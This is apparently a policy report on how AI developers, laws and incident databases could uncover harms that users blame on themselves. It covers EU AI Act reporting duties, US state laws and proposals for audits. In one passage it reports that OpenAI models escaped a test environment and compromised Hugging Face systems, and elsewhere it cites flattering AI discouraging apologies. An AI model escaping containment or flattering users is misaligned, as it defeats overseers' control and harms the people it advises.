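| Invite bad outcomes, not only bad answers | "Did anything go badly after you used the assistant's help?" | Tested in surveys: patients recalled more injuries when interviewers also asked about events without naming a cause |
| Leave out fault | "You don't need to know what caused it." | Untested, but Britain's Yellow Card scheme asks only for a suspicion |
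| Ask again later | "You asked us to check how things went. What happened?" | Tested only as part of a package: the reminder cards for hospital staff |
| Accept reports from others | "I'm writing about: myself, a relative or friend, a patient" | Untested, but relatives and friends told a support group about isolation that users left out |
| Show similar cases | "Twelve other people have described something like this." | Untested, but some subpostmasters stopped blaming themselves when they heard of others |

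When the developer gives the advice, it should ask permission to send a later message, for example by offering to check in after six weeks, because an unexpected question about a quarrel could upset the user or appear on a screen that someone else can see. The developer should also record how many people it messages, because otherwise a rise in reports might mean only that it had sent more messages.

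People reporting a harm should see similar cases only after they have described their own, so that they don't copy what others wrote. One of two chatbot bills introduced in Virginia in 2026 would have required companies to publish an anonymised catalogue of incidents that users reported, which would have given people cases to compare with their own. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, describes the bill.

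Relatives, friends and clinicians can describe an outcome without access to the conversation. Anna's friend could have reported that the message sounded like a lawyer's letter, if they had guessed where it came from. The developer can record such a report without opening Anna's account, then look for similar ones.

People also need to know whom to tell. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none named a person responsible for AI accountability at any level of the company. This makes it harder to follow up a problem.

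A developer can test the new wording by showing it to a random half of its users and the old complaint form to the rest. For product A, each half would include about 3,500 people who noticed a harm and blame themselves for it. If 5 percent of those people reported the harm when shown the new wording, and almost none did when shown the old form, the difference of about 175 reports would be easy to see.

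### The costs of inviting more reports

Many of the extra reports would describe losses the assistant didn't cause. In the earlier example trial, about 200 of the 250 users who lost someone close to them would have done so anyway. If all 250 reported it, about four in five reports would be false alarms about the assistant, even though the losses were real. The developer should use such reports to decide what to investigate and not count them as harms.

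Shalviri and colleagues found no study that had counted false reports. The average increase was 2.5 times for reports where the drug was the likely cause and 3.0 times for all reports, so the drug may have been the likely cause only slightly less often in the extra reports than in the old ones. Both figures are too uncertain to establish this.

A form can also prompt mistaken reports. Someone who reads that other users lost friends after taking an assistant's advice may start to blame the assistant for an ordinary falling-out. Comparing reports from before and after the developer publicises a problem will help to show how often this happens, though publicity also encourages people with genuine cases to report them.

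A kind reply to a report could excuse someone who really did behave badly. An experiment described earlier found that flattering AI made people less willing to apologise after a conflict, and such a reply could have the same effect. The developer could tell Anna that others have described something similar and that it is checking whether the assistant played a part, but it shouldn't tell her that the lost friendship wasn't her fault. She might still want to apologise to her friend.

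### What European law requires

Developers may not want to invite reports that make their products look worse, so some governments require them to disclose incidents. A law is more likely to uncover harms that users blame on themselves if it requires developers to look for harm, not just report the harm they already know about.

The European Union's AI Act does some of both. An amending regulation postponed several of the Act's deadlines and, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone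 has died.

Article 72 comes closer to a duty to look for harm, but it is meant to check that a system still meets the Act's technical and organisational requirements. It doesn't require a provider to ask people how things turned out. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, and could recommend user surveys in it.

Neither article would help Anna, because an assistant that drafts a message to a friend would not normally count as a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those for law enforcement and border control. The duties also have little effect yet. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices.

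The harm must also be severe. The Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Under the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), the system must have caused the harm or be likely to have caused it. Seghir and van den Broek, two business consultants, point out that output that nudges a person towards a harmful choice can count. A harm can therefore count under the Act even if it followed from the user's own decision and the user blames themselves.

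Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Those that sign it must look for serious incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell users how to report such incidents.

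The code also requires monitoring after release and suggests methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, public forums and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Its section on assessing risks mentions surveys and interviews about how models affect people, "including vulnerable groups", so a team that wants to survey users can cite the code in support. But these methods are examples, and a developer could use a feedback form and skip the survey. The monitoring also concerns "systemic" risks, and thousands of separate quarrels might never qualify as a systemic risk.

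For serious harm to physical or mental health, the code's 15-day deadline starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, summarizes the duty as "to report what is known", so a developer that never learns why a user was harmed has nothing to report.

Under Article 85 of the Act, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken it can also complain to the authorities themselves. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises assistants that run on their provider's own model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and it can act on such complaints. But Anna doesn't think the developer did anything wrong, let alone illegal.

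The authorities do respond when an incident is obvious. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office, but they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Someone who is ashamed of a message has less reason to speak up than a company whose systems have been attacked.

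### What American state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the most powerful models and include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

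New York's governor signed amendments to its RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

These laws focus on catastrophes. One of New York's examples of a critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes death or injury. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 didn't even cover the attack on Hugging Face.

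New York will let the public report incidents too. But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists what a report must contain, including the reasons why the incident "qualifies as a critical safety incident". People will therefore have to make a legal argument as well as blame the product.

Laws on chatbots come closer to addressing everyday harm. According to JCOTS, 16 states passed such laws in the first seven months of 2026. Most of the proposals it reviewed share core provisions, including regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human, procedures for detecting users at risk of suicide or self-harm, and reports on safety metrics and incidents. Detecting a crisis in a conversation is a form of active surveillance, since the user doesn't have to complain. But it covers only a few severe harms, and only those that show up in the chat.

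One of the two Virginia bills would have required companies to report within 15 days any "known" death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot. A company could have met that duty without looking for such harms, since it had to report only the ones it knew about. But the bill would also have required companies to have systems for identifying users who were becoming emotionally dependent, which would have meant looking for signs of dependence.

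| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a company must report | Must it look for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Little practical effect before December 2027 | Serious incidents it becomes aware of | It must monitor performance but need not ask users |
| EU code for the most capable models | Voluntary, though the duties behind it are enforceable | Serious incidents involving its model that it becomes aware of | It must check outside sources, and it chooses how to monitor |
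| California SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incidents it discovers | Not for everyday harm |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | Not for everyday harm |
| State chatbot laws | 16 passed in 2026 by the end of July | Often safety metrics and incidents | Usually only for signs of suicide or self-harm |

California may go further. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Governor Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and expanded incident reporting. In November, the state announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Expanded reporting would do little for people who blame themselves if it still began with incidents companies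 already know about.

### What public incident databases look for

Public databases find AI harms mainly through news coverage. The OECD's monitor automatically collects incidents from news sources around the world, according to a note on the AI Incident Database's page for *Incident 975*. That incident concerns at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. The database records them all as one entry, based on one news article, so the number of entries can't be used to estimate how many people were harmed.

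The database does have a feature that could help people who think they are the only one affected. Under each incident, a prompt labelled "Seen something similar?" lets readers submit "variants", which are cases with the same causes, harms and AI system. Unlike ordinary incidents, variants don't need to have been reported elsewhere. If a journalist wrote about friendships damaged by AI-drafted messages, Anna could add her own case without finding a reporter to cover it. But somebody would have to publish that first story, and Anna would have to find it and recognise her own experience in it.

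### Proposals for finding harm before anyone reports it

Several proposals would let outsiders search for problems instead of waiting for the developer to disclose them. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies accept reports of flaws from outside researchers, much as software companies accept reports of security holes. They recommended a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports to every affected developer.

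The European code contains a version of this. Developers that sign it must usually give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules. They normally can't delay publishing a finding by more than 30 business days. But evaluators get access to the model, not to users or their conversations. They could study how the assistant drafts messages like Anna's but wouldn't learn what happened to the people who sent them.

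Governments could also monitor the people who use AI, much as they monitor patients for harm from medicines. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested in 2023 that they could borrow from the FDA's oversight of medicines, which continues after a product goes on sale. This would be harder for AI, because the FDA can search health records but no institution records harms such as lost friendships. JCOTS suggests a more modest version, in which Virginia's mental health department would collect data from local public services on crises associated with digital technology. A clinician can ask about chatbots even if the patient blames only themselves, so this could find cases that complaints would miss, though it would still miss anyone who never sought treatment.

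Researchers could also get access to usage data. JCOTS wants legislation to close the information gap between companies, the public and independent researchers, and argues that a lack of data delayed action on social media. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. For AI assistants, conversations alone wouldn't be enough, so the most useful access would let researchers invite a random sample of users into a study, without the developer choosing them.

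In a user-led audit, users collect the evidence themselves. Hong Shen and colleagues described in 2021 how ordinary people had noticed bias in everyday software and tested it together. Most such efforts begin when someone suspects the product, and people who blame themselves don't. A consumer group could avoid this problem by asking 500 members to spend three months recording every piece of important advice they took from an assistant and what came of it. The members wouldn't be typical users, and keeping a diary might make them more careful, but they could compare their failures with one another's.

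### What developers object to

Privacy is the most serious objection to giving outsiders data, because even volunteers may tell an assistant things about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Removing names would help, but Anna's friend may still be recognisable from the story.

Developers also worry about cost and security. Industry responses to drafts of the European code argued that frequent reports would take safety staff away from more useful work, and that broad access for outside evaluators went well beyond normal practice. The final code addresses some of these concerns by letting developers set criteria for choosing evaluators and provide access on their own premises, and by excusing them from six-monthly updates when a model hasn't changed. Cost is a weaker objection for a large company. Paying 5,000 users $10 each to answer a survey would cost $50,000, although phone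 interviews and expert reviews would add a good deal to that.

Liability is harder to deal with. A developer that searches for harm creates a record that a lawyer can use against it, and if the law covers only known incidents, finding more of them also creates new duties. A competitor that never looks avoids both problems, though ignorance doesn't fully protect it from liability. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer, but that customer knew where the false information came from and complained. People who blame themselves are much less likely to bring a claim.

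Giving developers some credit for looking for harms could reduce the penalty for doing so. Under California's SB 813, Moses explains, companies can choose to have a government-approved auditor examine them, and if someone later sues, a court can treat the audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. A victim can therefore still win. But because the audits are voluntary, the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to request one.

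A law could instead require every large developer to commission the same kind of audit each year. An independent team would question a random sample of people who had asked for advice about relationships, health or money, and publish its questions, its response rate and a range for the harm it found. No developer would look worse than its competitors merely because it had checked. Legislators would have to decide which harms to include. They could reasonably start with large financial losses and missed medical treatment, which are easier to verify than the reason a friendship ended.
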